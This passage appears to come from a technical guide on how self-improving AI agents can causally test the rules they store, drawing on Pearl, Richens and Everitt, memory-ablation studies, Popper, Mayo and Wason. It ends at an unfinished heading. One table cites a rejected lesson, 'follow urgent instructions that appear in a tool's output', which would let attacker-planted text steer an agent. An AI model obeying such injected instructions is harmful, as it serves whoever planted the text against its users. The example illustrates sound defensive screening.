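If a rule fails in another department, the agent doesn't know which difference between the departments caused the failure. It can often learn more by changing one thing on purpose. Such experiments help determine whether the feature a rule relies on causes success and whether the rule itself caused the agent's success, which are easy to confuse.

Whether a behaviour causes success and whether a rule about it helps the agent can have different answers. Planning may well cause success, but the rule "write a plan before you start" adds nothing if the agent would have planned anyway. A rule can also help by relying on a proxy. For example, trusting files labelled "final" helps if software adds that word only to checked files.

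### Forcing a variable to take a value

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $\text{do}(X=x)$ for an intervention that sets a variable $X$ to the value $x$, regardless of what normally determines it, and lets everything else respond as usual. Nailing down the needle of Woodward's barometer is an example. The ordinary conditional probability $P(S \mid X=x)$ is the probability of $S$ among cases where $X$ happened to equal $x$, while $P(S \mid \text{do}(X=x))$ is the probability of $S$ if someone set $X$ to $x$.

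Suppose an agent has a log of 100 tasks. For each one, the log shows whether the task was easy, whether the agent wrote a plan, and whether it succeeded. The agent planned on every easy task and on none of the hard ones:

| Task | Plan | Tasks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 50 | 40 |
| Hard | No | 50 | 20 |

Perhaps only planning matters, and any task succeeds 80% of the time with a plan and 40% without one. Or perhaps only difficulty matters, and easy tasks succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 40%, with or without a plan. Both explanations predict exactly this table, so observing even a million tasks would not distinguish them. Making the agent plan on hard tasks would, because 80% of those tasks will succeed if only planning matters and 40% if only difficulty matters.

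Write $e$ for difficulty, $p$ for planning and $s$ for success. The probability of any combination of the three is

$$P(e,p,s) = P(e)\,P(p \mid e)\,P(s \mid e,p).$$

An intervention on planning removes the middle factor, because difficulty no longer affects whether the agent plans. Adding up over easy and hard tasks then gives

$$P(s \mid \text{do}(p)) = \sum_e P(e)\,P(s \mid e,p).$$

To use this formula, the agent needs its success rate on hard tasks when it plans, and its log contains no such tasks. If it had sometimes planned on hard tasks, it could calculate the answer from the log alone, provided that difficulty was the only thing that affected both planning and success. An unrecorded common cause, such as how clearly the user described the task, would make the calculation wrong. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to plan, neither difficulty nor clarity can influence the decision,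 so it doesn't need to know about either.

### The causal hierarchy

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. An *associational* question is how often tasks with plans succeed. An *interventional* question is how often tasks would succeed if the agent always planned. A *counterfactual* question is whether a particular task that failed without a plan would have succeeded with one.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published the *causal hierarchy theorem* in 2022. As Richens and Everitt (2024) summarise it in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, someone who can answer every associational question still almost always lacks the information to answer every interventional one. An agent that only observes therefore cannot overcome this limit by keeping a longer or more accurate log. It can still answer some causal questions from its log, as the formula for planning does when the log contains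 the right cases. Extra assumptions about how the world works can also supply the missing information.

Richens and Everitt point out that perfect knowledge of how two variables vary together is generally not enough to tell which causes the other. For instance, if jobs with long log files also have long run times, writing the logs might slow the jobs down, or longer jobs might write more to their logs.

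### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt also worked in the opposite direction, asking what an agent must have learned if it already copes well with a wide range of changes.

In this set-up, an agent observes some features of its environment and makes a decision, and its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and its own. The environment then changes through *local interventions*, each of which alters one variable in a fixed way that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding a fixed amount. Random mixtures of these interventions are also possible. The agent is told which intervention took place and must choose a policy without further training.

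The main result needs these assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable.
- Whoever analyses the agent knows its utility function and the list of variables.

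Except in finely tuned cases, the analyst can then reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the utility from the agent's choices alone. If the agent always chooses perfectly, the model is exact. If the agent has a little regret, the model's errors grow roughly in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

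The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent must either retry a failed request or give up. A retry is worth 1 if the server is up and −1 if it is down, and giving up is worth 0. The analyst wants to find $p$, the probability that the server is up if someone stops all maintenance on it. She tells the agent that a random device will stop the maintenance with probability $q$, and otherwise force the server down. The expected value of a retry is then

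$$q(2p-1) - (1-q) = 2pq - 1,$$

so a perfect agent retries whenever $q$ is above $1/(2p)$. If the agent switches from giving up to retrying at $q = 0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8.

Suppose a similar test shows that the server is up only 20% of the time if someone starts maintenance. The analyst then knows that maintenance affects the server, and by how much, even though she observed only decisions about retrying. The full proof repeats this for one variable after another, working backwards from the direct causes of the utility to their own causes.

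Passing a few intervention tests is evidence only that an agent has learned the causal relations those tests required it to get right. The theorem requires low regret under every local intervention, and an agent that responds correctly when maintenance starts may still fail when the network changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes has learned a less complete causal model.

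Low regret is a much stronger condition than a positive gain. An agent can gain from retrying failed downloads without knowing how often retries succeed, so a rule can be invariant while encoding very little of a causal model.

For a self-improving agent, the most useful consequence is probably a limit on what it can learn from its record. If the record fits two causal explanations, and the best action after some future change depends on which is true, no learning method can guarantee low regret from that record alone. Such a guarantee would imply that the record could show which explanation was right.

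### Extensions and objections

The first assumption rules out agents that change their environment, as real agents usually do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the result to such agents in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue goals over several steps in a fixed, fully observed environment. The analyst offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "make $n$ attempts and succeed at most $k$ times" and "make $n$ attempts and succeed more than $k$ times". The agent's choice indicates which it can achieve more reliably. If the agent handles goals of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the analyst can estimate any transition probability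 $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound falls from about 19 percentage points for goals of 11 steps to about 6 points for goals of 101 steps. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any model of the environment. Success on one-step tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows the consequences of its actions.

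These theorems require good performance on every goal or change they cover. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces this requirement with a limit on average regret over a specified family of test goals, which is closer to what a benchmark measures. Its results also cover agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment, as do those in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. For example, an agent whose tasks all require a summary file doesn't need to learn what happens when it writes an unnecessary one.

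*World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect any agent to know its whole environment. One poorly understood transition can ruin a worst-case guarantee, even if the agent almost never encounters it. The paper therefore proposes certifying only the parts of the model that a given task needs. This approach seems better suited to testing single rules. To trust a rule about retries, the agent needs to know whether servers recover with time, but it doesn't need a model of the whole network.

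An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, raises two objections to the original theorem. The first is that the agent is given a description of each intervention, whereas real agents have to detect changes from their own observations. Richens and Everitt had argued that this makes their result stronger, because adapting to an unknown change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. Their argument defends the theorem, but an agent that passes a test when told what changed may still fail when it has to detect the change itself.

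The post also objects that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An analyst can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but this does not show that the agent uses one internally. Behaviour may be enough for deciding whether to trust the agent. But the theorem can't show whether the relevant knowledge lies in a stored rule or in the language model's weights, so even a perfectly robust agent could have a rulebook that contributes nothing.

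### Forty successes with the rule and forty without it

Suppose a server sometimes rejects an agent's requests, and the agent has stored the rule "wait, then retry". It applies the rule to 50 rejected requests, and 40 succeed on the retry. This 80% success rate looks like good evidence for the rule.

The agent then restores the situation just after each rejection and runs it again without the rule. Its language model already knows that retrying is sensible, so it retries at once, and 40 of the 50 requests succeed. The estimated effect of the rule is

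$$\frac{40}{50} - \frac{40}{50} = 0.$$

The original successes provide no evidence that the rule helped. If waiting only adds delay, the agent would do better to drop the rule. But fifty requests are too few to rule out a modest effect. If the outcomes with and without the rule vary independently, the difference between them has a standard error of eight percentage points, so these results are compatible with a true effect of ten points in either direction.

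The result also depends on what "without the rule" means. If the agent had forbidden all retries in the second set of runs, every rejected request would have stayed rejected, and the rule would have seemed to raise success from 0% to 80%. That comparison measures the value of retrying. To decide whether to store the rule, the agent should delete only the instruction and otherwise act as usual.

An agent can also succeed while holding a false belief about why. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) calls this "spurious success". It proposes that the agent log its causal hypothesis, its action, the outcome it predicted and the outcome it observed. If the agent had predicted that only 30% of requests would succeed without waiting, the replays would show a large error in that prediction, even though 80% of the original requests succeeded.

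### Would this request have failed?

Equal totals mean that the rule's average effect was zero. It might have changed nothing, or it might have rescued ten requests and spoiled ten others. Waiting could help when an overloaded server needs time to recover, and hurt when a login expires during the wait. If the rule had such mixed effects, the agent should narrow it instead of deleting it.

To find out which requests the rule rescued, the agent has to answer a counterfactual question about each one. Let $u_i$ stand for everything that affects request $i$ apart from the rule, such as the load on the server and the random choices of the language model. Let $f(1,u_i)$ be the outcome with the rule and $f(0,u_i)$ the outcome without it, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average effect is

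$$\mathbb{E}[f(1,u) - f(0,u)],$$

while the effect on one request is

$$f(1,u_i) - f(0,u_i).$$

The same $u_i$ has to appear in both terms. If the replay happens under new random conditions, the agent compares $f(1,u_i)$ with $f(0,u_i')$, and some of the difference is luck. Suppose waiting never affects anything and every attempt has an independent 80% chance of success. Among 50 replayed requests, the agent would then see an average of

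$$50 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 8$$

apparent rescues and eight apparent failures caused by the rule. If it wrote a lesson about each of these, all sixteen would be false.

More replays give a better estimate of the average effect, but they may never answer the counterfactual question. Nayebi proved that even knowing exactly what each action does on average does not generally determine counterfactuals. Suppose requests succeed 80% of the time both with and without waiting. One hidden condition might decide both outcomes, in which case the rule never matters, or separate conditions might decide them, in which case the rule changes the result of about a third of requests. Any experiment that uses new conditions for each attempt gives the same results in both cases.

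In a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of its working environment, an agent can hold many conditions fixed by restoring the files and the clock, reusing the random numbers, and replaying a server's recorded replies. These methods work best for ordinary software. Replay has gaps, though: if the agent retries a request ten seconds earlier than before, there is no recorded reply for that moment. Reusing a language model's random numbers is also imperfect, because once one word of its text changes, the same numbers select among different continuations.

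An agent can usually decide whether to keep a rule from the rule's average effect within its scope, which it can estimate with the paired tests described earlier. The harder comparison matters when an agent writes a lesson after a single task. A lesson such as "I succeeded because I waited" is a claim about one episode, and the agent should be cautious about storing it if it can't replay that episode.

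### Meaningless text in the agent's memory

An agent may also store a rule and then ignore it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering what agents had stored and running them again. Their study covered four systems, thirteen language models and nine benchmarks.

The systems store two kinds of experience. *Raw* experience means complete records of earlier successful attempts, and *condensed* experience means lessons and summaries a model wrote from such records. ExpeL collects both before it starts work. Dynamic Cheatsheet also uses both but updates them as it works, and G-Memory does the same for a group of agents. ReasoningBank stores only condensed lessons.

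The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They emptied the condensed lessons, distorted key details, substituted unrelated advice, or filled the space with meaningless characters. If an agent relies on the content of its memory, these changes should affect its performance.

On most tasks, removing agents' raw records made them perform substantially worse, and emptying or replacing the records had a similar effect. Most changes to the condensed lessons had almost no effect. On two knowledge benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and an engineering test from MMLU-Pro, agents were about equally sensitive to changes in the records and the lessons. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, larger models solved more tasks but still hardly responded to changes in the lessons.

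The agents might have ignored the lessons only because the raw records were more useful. ReasoningBank offers a way to check this because it has no raw records. Removing its lessons reduced success on all four groups of WebArena tasks tested. But replacing them with unrelated advice or meaningless characters did little harm, and sometimes slightly improved the agent's performance. Apparently, much of the benefit came from having some text in that part of the prompt, regardless of its content.

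The usual comparison between an agent with a rule and one without it measures the effect of the rule's content together with the effect of adding any text at all. An agent could separate these effects by comparing its rule both with no text and with unrelated text of the same length and format, which acts like the placebo in a medical trial. If the rule works no better than the unrelated text, its benefit doesn't depend on its content.

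Replacing the original lessons with corrupted or irrelevant text reduced performance very little. The agent may have ignored the bad text, which would explain why it did no harm, but the agent should still have lost any help that the content of the original lessons had provided. However, these results are averages over whole collections of lessons, so they could hide a few valuable lessons among many that make no difference.

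According to Zhao and colleagues, lessons have a weak effect because many are too vague to guide an action, the model gives more weight to other parts of its prompt, and on some tasks it already knows enough to succeed. The agent should rewrite vague lessons, but it can delete accurate ones that the model already knows. An ignored lesson may become a risk if the agent later moves to a model that follows instructions more closely, because the lesson's past results provide almost no evidence about what will happen when a model follows it.

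### Changing one fact about a patient

Another way to test an agent is to keep its rules fixed and change the case. Turk (May 2026) did this in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, with six language models and 224 cancer cases for which expert panels had already agreed on recommended treatments. The usual score measures how much of the experts' advice appears in a model's answer, so a model that recommends the same drug combination to every patient with pancreatic cancer can score well. If a patient has never had treatment, the model would get the same credit whether or not it took that into account.

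Turk wrote twelve changes to the patient records and stated in advance how each should alter the recommendations. For example, some breast cancers have high levels of a protein called HER2, and certain drugs target it. When a record is changed from HER2-positive to HER2-negative, the model should stop recommending those drugs. It scores 1 if it drops them all, 0.5 if it drops some or only expresses doubt, and 0 if it still recommends them. Another language model assigned the scores.

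| Change to the record | Scored cases | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier treatment failed | 269 | 58.2% | 86.8% |
| A tumour marker changed | 129 | 32.6% | 52.3% |
| Tumour markers removed | 80 | 22.5% | 40.6% |
| Surgery history changed | 306 | 3.9% | 17.2% |

Grok 4.20 agreed least with the experts but scored highest for responding to changes. GPT-5 agreed most with the experts but came fourth for responding to changes. With only six models, the negative correlation between the two rankings could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.36$). The examples still show that a model's agreement with experts on the original cases is a poor guide to how it responds when the facts change.

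Turk also tested agents that had to look up the patient's record section by section, using 100 of the surgery changes. Five of the six models improved, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points, but the best scored only 27.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at 5%, although it looked at the same sections as the others. This suggests that it had trouble using the information rather than finding it.

Stating the expected change in advance prevents the tester from justifying whatever answer comes back, but it doesn't ensure that the expectation is right. Turk wrote the list of changes himself, without independent clinical review. When medical professionals examined 100 results, they judged 37 of the altered cases medically incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery cases.

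The problem was often that the edit changed only part of the record. If someone deletes the entry for an operation but leaves other notes that refer to it, a careful doctor would assume the entry was missing by mistake. A model that kept its recommendations for this reason would score zero. Turk reports that the low surgery scores persisted when he excluded the incoherent cases, but this left only 20 of the 49 reviewed surgery cases. The professionals gave answers on these changes an average score of 9%, close to the automatic judge's 10%, although the two often disagreed about individual answers.

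A self-improving agent could use the same method before it stores a rule. If the rule is "use the large-file procedure for files over ten megabytes", the agent can copy a task, shrink the file below that size, and check whether it changes procedure. It must update anything else that depends on the file's size, such as a row count in the task description, or it will repeat the mistake in the surgery cases. It should also run the unchanged task several times, because a language model may change its answer even when the facts stay the same.

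### Experiments that agents can't run, and misleading ones

Some interventions are impossible. Nobody can undo a patient's surgery to see how the treatment would have gone without it, and an agent can't change last year's market prices. Others are possible but too expensive or dangerous. Suspending the rule "confirm the account number before sending money" for a hundred real payments might give a clear answer, but some of the money might never be recovered. The rules whose failure would do the most harm are therefore often the hardest to test this way.

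An agent can avoid the damage a physical intervention might cause by testing it in a simulator. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) proposes that robots try out interventions in an internal causal model, so that they need fewer costly physical experiments. In this conceptual framework, the robot keeps revising its model as it interacts with the world.

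The result of a simulated intervention depends on what the simulator assumes. Waiting cannot help if the simulated server accepts each request with a fixed probability of 80%, but it is bound to help if the server always recovers after five seconds. An agent would learn nothing about the real server by running either simulation more times. The simulation becomes useful once the agent has checked its important assumptions, in this case by observing how quickly real servers recover.

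Removing one rule at a time can also mislead when rules interact. Suppose an agent has the rules "wait, then retry" and "if a request fails, use the backup server". With neither rule it completes 50% of its tasks, and with either one or both it completes 80%. If it removes only one rule, its score doesn't change, so each rule appears useless, but if it removes both, its score drops by 30 percentage points.

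Other rules work only as a pair. One might tell the agent to save its results in a temporary file, and the other to read them from that file in the next step. Removing either rule loses the whole benefit, so adding up the effects of the two removals would count it twice.

An agent can avoid the first mistake by deleting one rule at a time and retesting the rest after each deletion. Testing every combination is rarely possible, because even the 37 selected skills in the study by Shang and colleagues have about 137 billion combinations. The agent could instead include each rule at random in each test run. In the example with the backup server, each rule would then show an average effect of 15 points, because the other rule would be absent half the time. This would show that both rules can be useful, but the agent would still need to separately test the collection it intends to keep.

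Deleting a rule also doesn't recreate the agent as it would be if it had never learned the rule. As Shang and colleagues found with the faulty Git skill, rules derived from a deleted one can remain and keep causing failures. To measure the full effect of having learned a rule, the agent would have to restart from a copy saved before it learned the rule and repeat its later learning without it.

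## Predicting where a rule should fail

An agent has to choose which cases to try, whether it removes the rule or alters the case. Randomly picked cases are mostly ordinary ones, where a sound rule and one fitted to its original cases often give the same result. The agent can learn more from each run by first writing down where the rule would fail if it were fitted.

The rule "trust documents with 'final' in their names" makes this difficult. If the agent takes a wrong figure from such a document, it can decide that the document was unusual, or that the rule only ever concerned contracts. Suppose it stores this instead:

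- The rule applies when a company file exists in several versions and one of them has "final" in its name.
- The agent should take its figures from that version.
- Those figures should agree with the ledger.
- A disagreement with the ledger, in any department, counts against the rule.

A wrong figure from another department now counts as a failure by the agent's own standard. The agent also knows to look for one in departments where people type file names by hand. Turk took the same precaution by stating, before any model answered, how each change to a patient record should alter the treatment.

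### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory earns support only from tests it could have failed. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he compared Einstein's theory of gravity with the psychology of Alfred Adler. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun would bend passing starlight by a certain amount, and astronomers at the eclipse of 1919 could have measured a different amount. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save a child. Adler's theory explains both acts as ways of overcoming feelings of inferiority, one by daring to commit a crime and the other by daring to attempt a rescue. Since the theory could have explained either act, neither supports it.

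Popper called a prediction *risky* if people who did not hold the theory would expect it to fail. Many lessons that agents store imply no such prediction. For example, "Check the output carefully" fits every success, and after a failure the agent can always conclude that it was not careful enough.

Popper denied that surviving risky tests makes a theory more probable. But an agent has to decide whether to keep a rule, so it needs some measure of what a pass is worth. The philosopher Deborah Mayo supplied one in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). In her account, a result is good evidence for a claim only if it fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. She calls this probability the *severity* of the test:

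$$\text{severity} = P(\text{a result that fits the claim less well} \mid \text{the claim is false}).$$

Suppose an agent tests the rule "always create a summary file" only on tasks that require a summary. If the rule always succeeds on such tasks even when it is too broad, the test cannot show that it is too broad, so the test's severity is zero no matter how many tasks the agent tries.

### Twenty ordinary passes or three boundary cases

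Likelihood ratios give a similar measure. Suppose an invariant rule passes an ordinary case with probability 0.95 and a fitted rule passes it with probability 0.90. Twenty independent passes then multiply the odds that the rule is invariant by

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{20} \approx 3.$$

Now suppose the agent tests the rule on boundary cases, where it should not apply. To pass one, the agent must do the task properly with the rule in its memory, usually by leaving the rule unused. Say it does so with probability 0.95 if the rule is invariant and 0.20 if the rule is fitted. Three passes multiply the odds by

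$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.20}\right)^{3} \approx 107.$$

If the agent began with odds of ten to one against the rule, the twenty ordinary passes alone would leave the odds at more than three to one against. The three boundary passes alone would bring them to nearly eleven to one in favour. With these figures, one boundary pass provides about as much evidence as 29 ordinary ones.

Mayo's measure ranks the tests in the same order. A fitted rule would fail at least one of the twenty ordinary cases with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, and at least one of the three boundary cases with probability $1 - 0.2^3 \approx 0.99$. It is therefore about fifteen times as likely to pass all twenty ordinary cases as to pass all three boundary cases.

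A failure on a boundary case divides the odds by sixteen, since $0.80/0.05 = 16$. That is strong evidence against the rule, but it doesn't refute it. In this example, the agent fails one case in twenty even with a sound rule, perhaps because a server was slow or the agent misread the task. A second, different boundary case is therefore worth running before deleting a rule that has otherwise been useful.

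The factor of 107 depends on the three cases being independent. Three documents that the same person named on the same afternoon are hardly more informative than one. It also depends on the agent having guessed how the rule might be fitted. Suppose there are two equally likely faults, and only one of them causes trouble on these boundary cases. With the other fault, the rule passes them 90% of the time, so three passes multiply the odds by only

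$$\frac{0.95^3}{0.5 \times 0.2^3 + 0.5 \times 0.9^3} \approx 2.3.$$

The existing cases have almost ruled out one fault but barely test for the other. More cases of the same kind would add little, so the agent would do better to look for a second kind of boundary case.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

People often test a rule only where they expect it to succeed. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set followed the rule. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

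Someone who suspects the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit the true rule, as would every other set of that kind, but the hypothesis is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted it at once, because that set also fits the true rule.

Six of the 29 people gave the right rule as their first answer. Thirteen reached one wrong conclusion, nine reached two or more, and one reached no conclusion. According to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), the people who were right first time proposed an average of 1.79 sets that conflicted with their current hypothesis for every set that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

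Every "yes" to a case that participants expected to fit was equally likely under the suspected rule and the real one, so it did not change the two rules' relative odds. The ratios show only a correlation. Clever participants may both choose better tests and think of better rules, so the experiment does not show that unsuccessful participants would have succeeded with different tests.

### When testing expected successes is sound

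An agent should sometimes test cases that fit its rule, not only cases outside it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is a general habit of *positive testing*, which means trying cases that fit the current hypothesis. *Negative testing* means trying cases that do not fit it. Either kind of test can refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis differs from the truth.

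For a self-improving agent, the hypothesis is that a rule helps throughout its claimed scope and nowhere else. Comparing that scope with the cases where the rule really helps gives these possibilities:

| Claimed scope | Can a test inside it expose the error? | Can a test outside it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Too broad | Yes | No |
| Overlaps the true scope, with errors on both sides | Yes | Yes |
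| Entirely wrong | Yes | Yes |

Wason's participants were in the position described by the top row. An agent that stores "always create a summary file" has the opposite problem, because its rule also covers tasks that need no summary. The agent can expose the error by testing the rule on the tasks it covers. It will miss the error only if it tests just the familiar ones.

Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often more efficient when the cases sought are rare. Suppose a rule helps on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the agent predicts that it will help on 100 but is right about only 50 of them. Testing a random task from the predicted 100 exposes an error half the time, compared with about 6% of the time (50 in 900) for a random task from the rest.

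Positive testing is therefore a reasonable default for an agent that tends to write rules too broadly, as the agents in Zhao and colleagues' study often did. Negative testing matters more after an agent has restricted a rule, because the rule may then be too narrow.

### Language models searching for a hidden rule

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on versions of Wason's task. In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers with words. If the hidden rule was "they are animals", for example, the model first saw three examples from a smaller category, such as vertebrates. On each turn it either stated a hypothesis and proposed three more items, or made a final guess. A second copy of the same model judged whether the items fit the rule. Each game lasted up to twenty turns, and twelve models played 100 games each.

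GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75% of games, and GPT-5-Nano did worst with 12%. Models that relied more on positive tests found fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78). Errors by the answering copy had almost no effect on success once the researchers controlled for the choice of tests, so bad feedback alone does not explain the weaker models' results.

The design of the games favours negative tests, because a model that sees only vertebrates will usually start with a hypothesis that is too narrow. A separate analysis found that this was the most common situation. The correlation is therefore evidence about such games, not a reason for agents to prefer negative tests in general. The 75% is also not necessarily the limit of what models can do, because newer ones have appeared since.

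Refuting a hypothesis did not guarantee finding a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its current hypothesis in 59% of its tests, more often than any other model, but it did not win the most games. When the strongest models failed, they had nearly always turned to hypotheses about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat considered at least one such hypothesis in 92% of the games it lost. An agent whose rule has failed could similarly make the mistake of explaining the failure by some accidental feature of the case.

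Jhaveri and colleagues kept the numbers but varied the hidden rule, and tested whether they could teach the model better habits. In one prompt, they told the model to take a property of its last proposal and try the opposite. In another, they asked it to find two rules at once, one for sets that conform and one for sets that don't. People do better on Wason's task with similar instructions.

These prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for models that reason at length before answering. Since only the instructions changed, this is better evidence than Wason's ratios that the choice of tests matters. For models that answered immediately, average success rose from 19% to 25% with the prompt about opposites but fell to 13% with the prompt about two rules. Extended reasoning also helped models without making them try more conflicting cases. With Qwen3-32B, it raised success from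 33% to 41% while the ratio of conflicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Success therefore depends on more than choosing good tests, and the rest is probably drawing the right conclusion from the answers.

### Testing a rule before storing it

A recent preprint applies these ideas to agents that write their own rules. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose *Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution*, in which an agent may store a lesson only after trying to break it. Each lesson must be a hypothesis with four parts:

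- a *precondition*, which describes when the lesson applies
- a *behaviour change*, which describes what the agent should do differently
- an *expected effect*, which the agent can look for afterwards
- a *verifier*, the program that scores the result

In one example, the precondition is that a user asks for a round-trip flight and gives the origin, destination and both dates. The behaviour change is to select the round-trip option and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search with both dates, and the verifier checks the booking database.

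The system temporarily adds the lesson to the agent and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of cases. By default, eight are *transfer cases*, where the lesson should help even though the details differ from the original task. Sixteen are *falsification cases*, which the system chooses because the lesson might go wrong there, and sixteen are *regression cases*, which the agent could already solve.

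There are four kinds of falsification case: cases near the edge of the rule's precondition, cases that resemble the intended ones but violate the precondition, past successes, and decoys that appear to fit the rule but need different behaviour. The system draws candidates from its archive, altered copies of the original task, and tasks written by a language model. It leaves out any case that the verifier cannot score reliably.

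Let $\Delta(x)$ be the score on case $x$ with the lesson minus the score without it. The system calculates

- $\hat{G}$, the average of $\Delta(x)$ over the transfer cases
- $\hat{F}$, the share of falsification cases where the score drops or the expected effect is missing
- $\hat{D}$, the average loss over the regression cases, with any gains counted as zero.

It commits the lesson to memory if

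$$\hat{G} \ge 0.03, \qquad \hat{F} \le 0.05 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{D} \le 0.01.$$

One failure in sixteen is 6.25%, so a single failed falsification case blocks a lesson. If we read the definition of $\hat{F}$ literally, a correct search counts as a failure on a decoy that asks for a one-way flight, because the search contains only one date and the expected effect is missing. The checker presumably has to treat the effect as satisfied when the lesson doesn't apply.

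If a lesson has enough gain but fails the other limits, the system may *refine* it once. It looks for a narrower precondition that excludes the failures while keeping most of the cases where the lesson did no harm. If it finds one, it rebuilds the case sets and tests the narrower lesson. If that lesson fails too, or if no simple precondition separates the failures, the system *rejects* it. Tang and colleagues describe one example of each decision:

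| Lesson | Transfer gain | Failed falsification cases | Average regression loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in both dates for a round trip | Above the 3% minimum | 0 of 16 | 0.6% | Commit |
| Edit the existing event when a request mentions "reschedule" | 10.4% | 3 of 16 | 2.7% | Refine |
| The same, if exactly one event matches and the user asks to change its time | 7.6% | 0 of 16 | 0.8% | Commit |
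| Follow urgent instructions that appear in a tool's output | Above the 3% minimum | 5 of 16 | 4.9% | Reject |

The calendar lesson was right for requests to move a meeting, but the agent also applied it when someone wanted a second meeting, a cancellation or a different reminder. The lesson about urgent instructions sped up some tasks by making the agent obey text that an attacker could have planted. An agent that looked only at transfer cases would have stored all of these lessons unchanged.

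The system can keep checking a lesson after storing it because the lesson states its expected effect. Each time the agent uses the lesson, the system records whether that effect appeared, and it stops retrieving the lesson if recent violations exceed a limit.

### What the falsification cases contributed

Tang and colleagues compare their method with about thirty other systems, but many of those used different language models, and a better model can account for a better score. The comparisons in which they removed one part of their own method deserve more weight:

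| Version | Transfer gain | Falsification failures | Harmful updates | WebArena tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.9% | 5.0% | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No falsification cases | 11.7% | 18.6% | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| No transfer cases | 9.8% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 36.8% |
| No regression cases | 12.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 38.2% |
| No narrowing | 10.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 37.1% |
| Language model as judge | 10.1% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 36.7% |
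| Lessons in free text | 9.2% | 16.7% | 11.3% | 35.6% |

Without falsification cases, the share of harmful updates (stored lessons that lower the score on separate held-out cases) rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Falsification failures also rose, from 5.0% to 18.6%, but this is less informative because a system that screens lessons with such cases will almost inevitably do better on them.

Storing lessons as free text did about as much damage as dropping the falsification cases. That makes sense, because a system cannot build cases just outside a lesson's scope if the lesson doesn't state its scope. In an earlier diagnostic experiment, Tang and colleagues also found that broad lessons did much more harm than specific ones on boundary cases.

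The figures for the version without falsification cases should be treated with some caution, because the paper describes that version in two ways. The results section describes it as the full method with only those cases removed, but the appendix describes a version that stores every lesson that helped on its original task, which would also remove the transfer and regression checks. If the experiment used the appendix version, some of the extra harm comes from losing those other checks. The effect on task success was 2.4 points on WebArena, much smaller than the effect on harmful updates. The paper is also a new preprint, so other groups have had little time to repeat the experiments.

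Choosing the cases deliberately seems to expose more bad lessons. With about eight cases per lesson, targeted selection detected roughly twice as many as purely random selection. Mixing kinds of cases worked better than using only those near the edge of the precondition or only old successes. We would expect this if lessons go wrong in several ways, as in the example with two equally likely faults.

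Testing a lesson on forty cases, each run with and without it, takes eighty runs, and the system may propose three lessons after a single task. An agent could use fewer runs by starting with the falsification cases and stopping at the first failure, but it would then have fewer failures to guide how it narrows the lesson.

### What sixteen clean cases establish

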